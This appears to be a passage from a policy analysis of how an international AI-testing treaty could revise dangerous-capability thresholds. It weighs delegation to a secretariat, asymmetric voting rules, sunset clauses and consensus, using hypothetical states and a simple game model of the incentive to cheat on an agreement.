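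### States set the threshold, staff write the test

Three mixed designs could shorten the delay without giving the staff every power. As Forethought summarises Posner and Sykes (2014), requiring more states to agree makes a decision harder to reach but lowers the risk that a majority will exploit the rest. The three designs can be compared on these two effects.

Under one design, states vote on the threshold and the secretariat writes and updates the tests. The secretariat could then adopt the new method on 1 January, and A's model would exceed the threshold of 65 that same day, with a score of 74. This would benefit governments that fear cyberattacks, as well as B for as long as A is ahead.

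But the staff could not safely adopt the harder tasks as well. If they did and A then blocked the lower threshold, A's model would score 60, below the threshold of 65, and its company would owe nothing. A might therefore praise the harder test in public.

The states could avoid the trap by approving a reference model that scored 65 on the original test instead of approving the score itself. Its score on each new set of tasks, here 50, would become the threshold. The staff would have to run the reference model with the old method, because the new one would raise its score, and therefore the threshold, and undo much of the correction.

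This design also gives the staff considerable hidden power. They could choose 20 million tokens or 200 million, and might know which choice would catch A's model. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report ability across a range of budgets, which would make such a choice visible. The states could go further and approve a sum of money, such as what a small criminal group could spend on one attack. The number of tokens would then rise as prices fell, without another vote.

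This kind of delegation has some historical support. In Forethought's account, the technical unions of the nineteenth century were among the first international bodies to give up unanimity, because their subjects were narrow and they relied on experts, who accepted being outvoted more easily than diplomats did. However, a postal or telegraph union could not delay a country's most valuable product. Forethought also cites a survey in which staff at international organisations associated independent secretariats with better problem-solving and consensus rules with worse, though these staff are hardly neutral about secretariats.

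### Tighten now, vote to loosen

Another design lets the secretariat tighten a rule at once but requires a vote to loosen it. The whole package would apply from 1 January, and A would need a majority to undo it. Delay would now hurt A, so A would want an early vote.

Somebody has to decide whether a change counts as tightening, and this package would not tighten the rule for everyone. Another company's model might have scored 66 on the old test and 48 on the new one. The package would stop requiring safeguards for that model while starting to require them for A's. The simplest solution is to run both tests until the states vote and require safeguards if a model exceeds either threshold, though this would roughly double the work.

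B could abuse this design by persuading the staff to adopt a test that burdens A's model most, then refusing to agree to loosen it. If loosening took two-thirds of ten states, B and three allies could keep a faulty test in force indefinitely. Governments that foresaw this would press the staff never to tighten anything, and the power might go unused. A would be protected if each tightening lapsed unless the states confirmed it, but under consensus A could also withhold its agreement until any tightening lapsed.

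Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss the reverse arrangement for rules built into AI chips, a ratchet that only allows rules to become more permissive. Chip users would not have to fear abusive new rules. But governments often want to start with mild rules and add restrictions when evidence of danger arrives, which this ratchet would prevent. Aarne and Petrie find the ratchet more plausible after a major accident, when states might start with very strict rules and relax them as they learned what was safe.

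A treaty could copy that by starting with a threshold of 40 and loosening it only by vote. Signing might be easier for A because it would already know the strictest threshold it could face. But the test would still go out of date when somebody found a better way to run models.

In Posner and Sykes's terms, the power to tighten a test immediately makes it easy to decide to tighten but not to loosen. Most of the risk of exploitation falls on the countries with the best models, whose signatures the treaty needs most.

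### Thresholds that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the parties renew it. In the classification by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) that Forethought reports, it would be a form of "transformative" flexibility, because it makes states reconsider the rule itself. "Adaptive" flexibility leaves the rule in place but lets a state depart from it in hard times, as the ship safety treaty does with its one-year exemptions. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal also say that treaty design is shaped by uncertainty about the state of the world, which a body that tests AI models faces a lot of.

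The delay formula can help set how long a threshold lasts. If the doubling time is 143 days, a one-year term allows nearly sixfold growth between reviews. Keeping growth below twofold requires a term shorter than 143 days, so states would have to renew the threshold about three times a year, which ten governments could manage only if most renewals were routine.

Who gains from a sunset clause depends on which rule applies after a threshold expires. If no threshold applies, A can block renewal and release its model without safeguards. If companies may not release any models, any state with a veto can block renewal to demand concessions from the others, and a state with no AI company would lose little by doing so.

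Aarne and Petrie address this problem for their chips. Every approving state would have to sign a new set of rules, which would last perhaps three months, after which the chips would lock. To prevent blackmail, a majority of the approvers could extend the old rules. They also warn that a government could sign the new rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Under a testing treaty, a government could similarly keep certifying its company's models under the expired test. Other members could refuse any certificate that didn't name the current version of the test.

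In this case, the majority extension would keep the treaty in force without adopting the new test. Nine states want the package and A doesn't. A new threshold needs every state's agreement, so the nine can only extend the old one, and A's model stays below it for another term.

A harsher default would change A's position. Suppose the threshold on the old test falls to 55 if the parties don't agree. The ozone treaty once used a similar default, scheduling cuts that went ahead unless a large majority stopped them. A's model scores 58 on the old test even with the old method, so A would now have a reason to bargain. B would have a reason to stall, at least until its own model reached 55. Aarne and Petrie's fallback for chips is similar, a restrictive baseline that puts pressure on the parties to agree but still allows ordinary uses if they don't.

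### The case for slow consensus

If nine states outvote A, A's government could tell its company to keep its best model for internal use or to hand over a weaker one for testing. It could also help the company prepare to leave the treaty's reach. The other states would then know less about A's models than they did under the outdated test. Forethought's review of the literature associates unanimity with slow decisions, but also with high compliance and a low risk of exploitation, which makes states more willing to join.

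A small model in Aarne and Petrie's report helps to show how much a lost vote might matter. Two rivals have an agreement, and each must decide whether to cheat. Mutual cooperation has a value of 1, while losing the race and a catastrophe each have a value of 0. Let *W* be the value of winning an AI race, *C* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and *p* the chance that whoever cheats first wins the race. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

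*W* × (1 − *C*) × *p* < 1

With their example values of 1.5 for *W* and 0.1 for *C*, the agreement holds if *p* is below 0.74. If A loses a vote and the agreement is then worth only 0.8 to it, the right-hand side drops to 0.8, and A gains by cheating once *p* exceeds 0.59. A now needs odds of about three to two to cheat, down from roughly three to one.

Fast procedures are also easier to capture. Aarne and Petrie warn that a controlling bloc could write rules that slow down the chips one rival mainly uses, or use such rules to force a leading country to share its technology. A bloc could similarly skew a test by choosing tasks that suit the weaknesses of its own models. A new method may also be a mistake. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model, partly because its test software breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated. Replicating a surprising result in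 several countries would take longer, and a slow procedure leaves time for it.

These are good arguments, but the same model also supports a reply. The model values cooperation at 1 because it assumes that the agreement prevents catastrophe. If an outdated test leaves a one-in-five chance of catastrophe even when everyone complies, cooperation is worth 0.8, and the agreement is as fragile for both sides as it was for A after A lost the vote. Consensus can keep A in a treaty whose test no longer detects the danger it was meant to detect.

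The high compliance under unanimity may also be weaker evidence for that procedure than it seems, because states that can veto a rule will mostly adopt rules they already meant to follow, and no one can violate a test that was vetoed. The slowness of unanimity does not prevent capture either. Aarne and Petrie note that when every approver must agree, the one most tolerant of risk effectively decides. Here that is A, whose company profits from the old test for as long as A withholds consent.

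The choice between a fast rule and a veto for A depends largely on what happens to a model that exceeds the threshold. If its company must add safeguards for 90 days while other institutes repeat the test, A loses little from a mistaken result and has little reason to hide the model, so a fast rule is worth the risk. If the company must shut the model down permanently, A loses far more, and its demand for a veto becomes much more reasonable.
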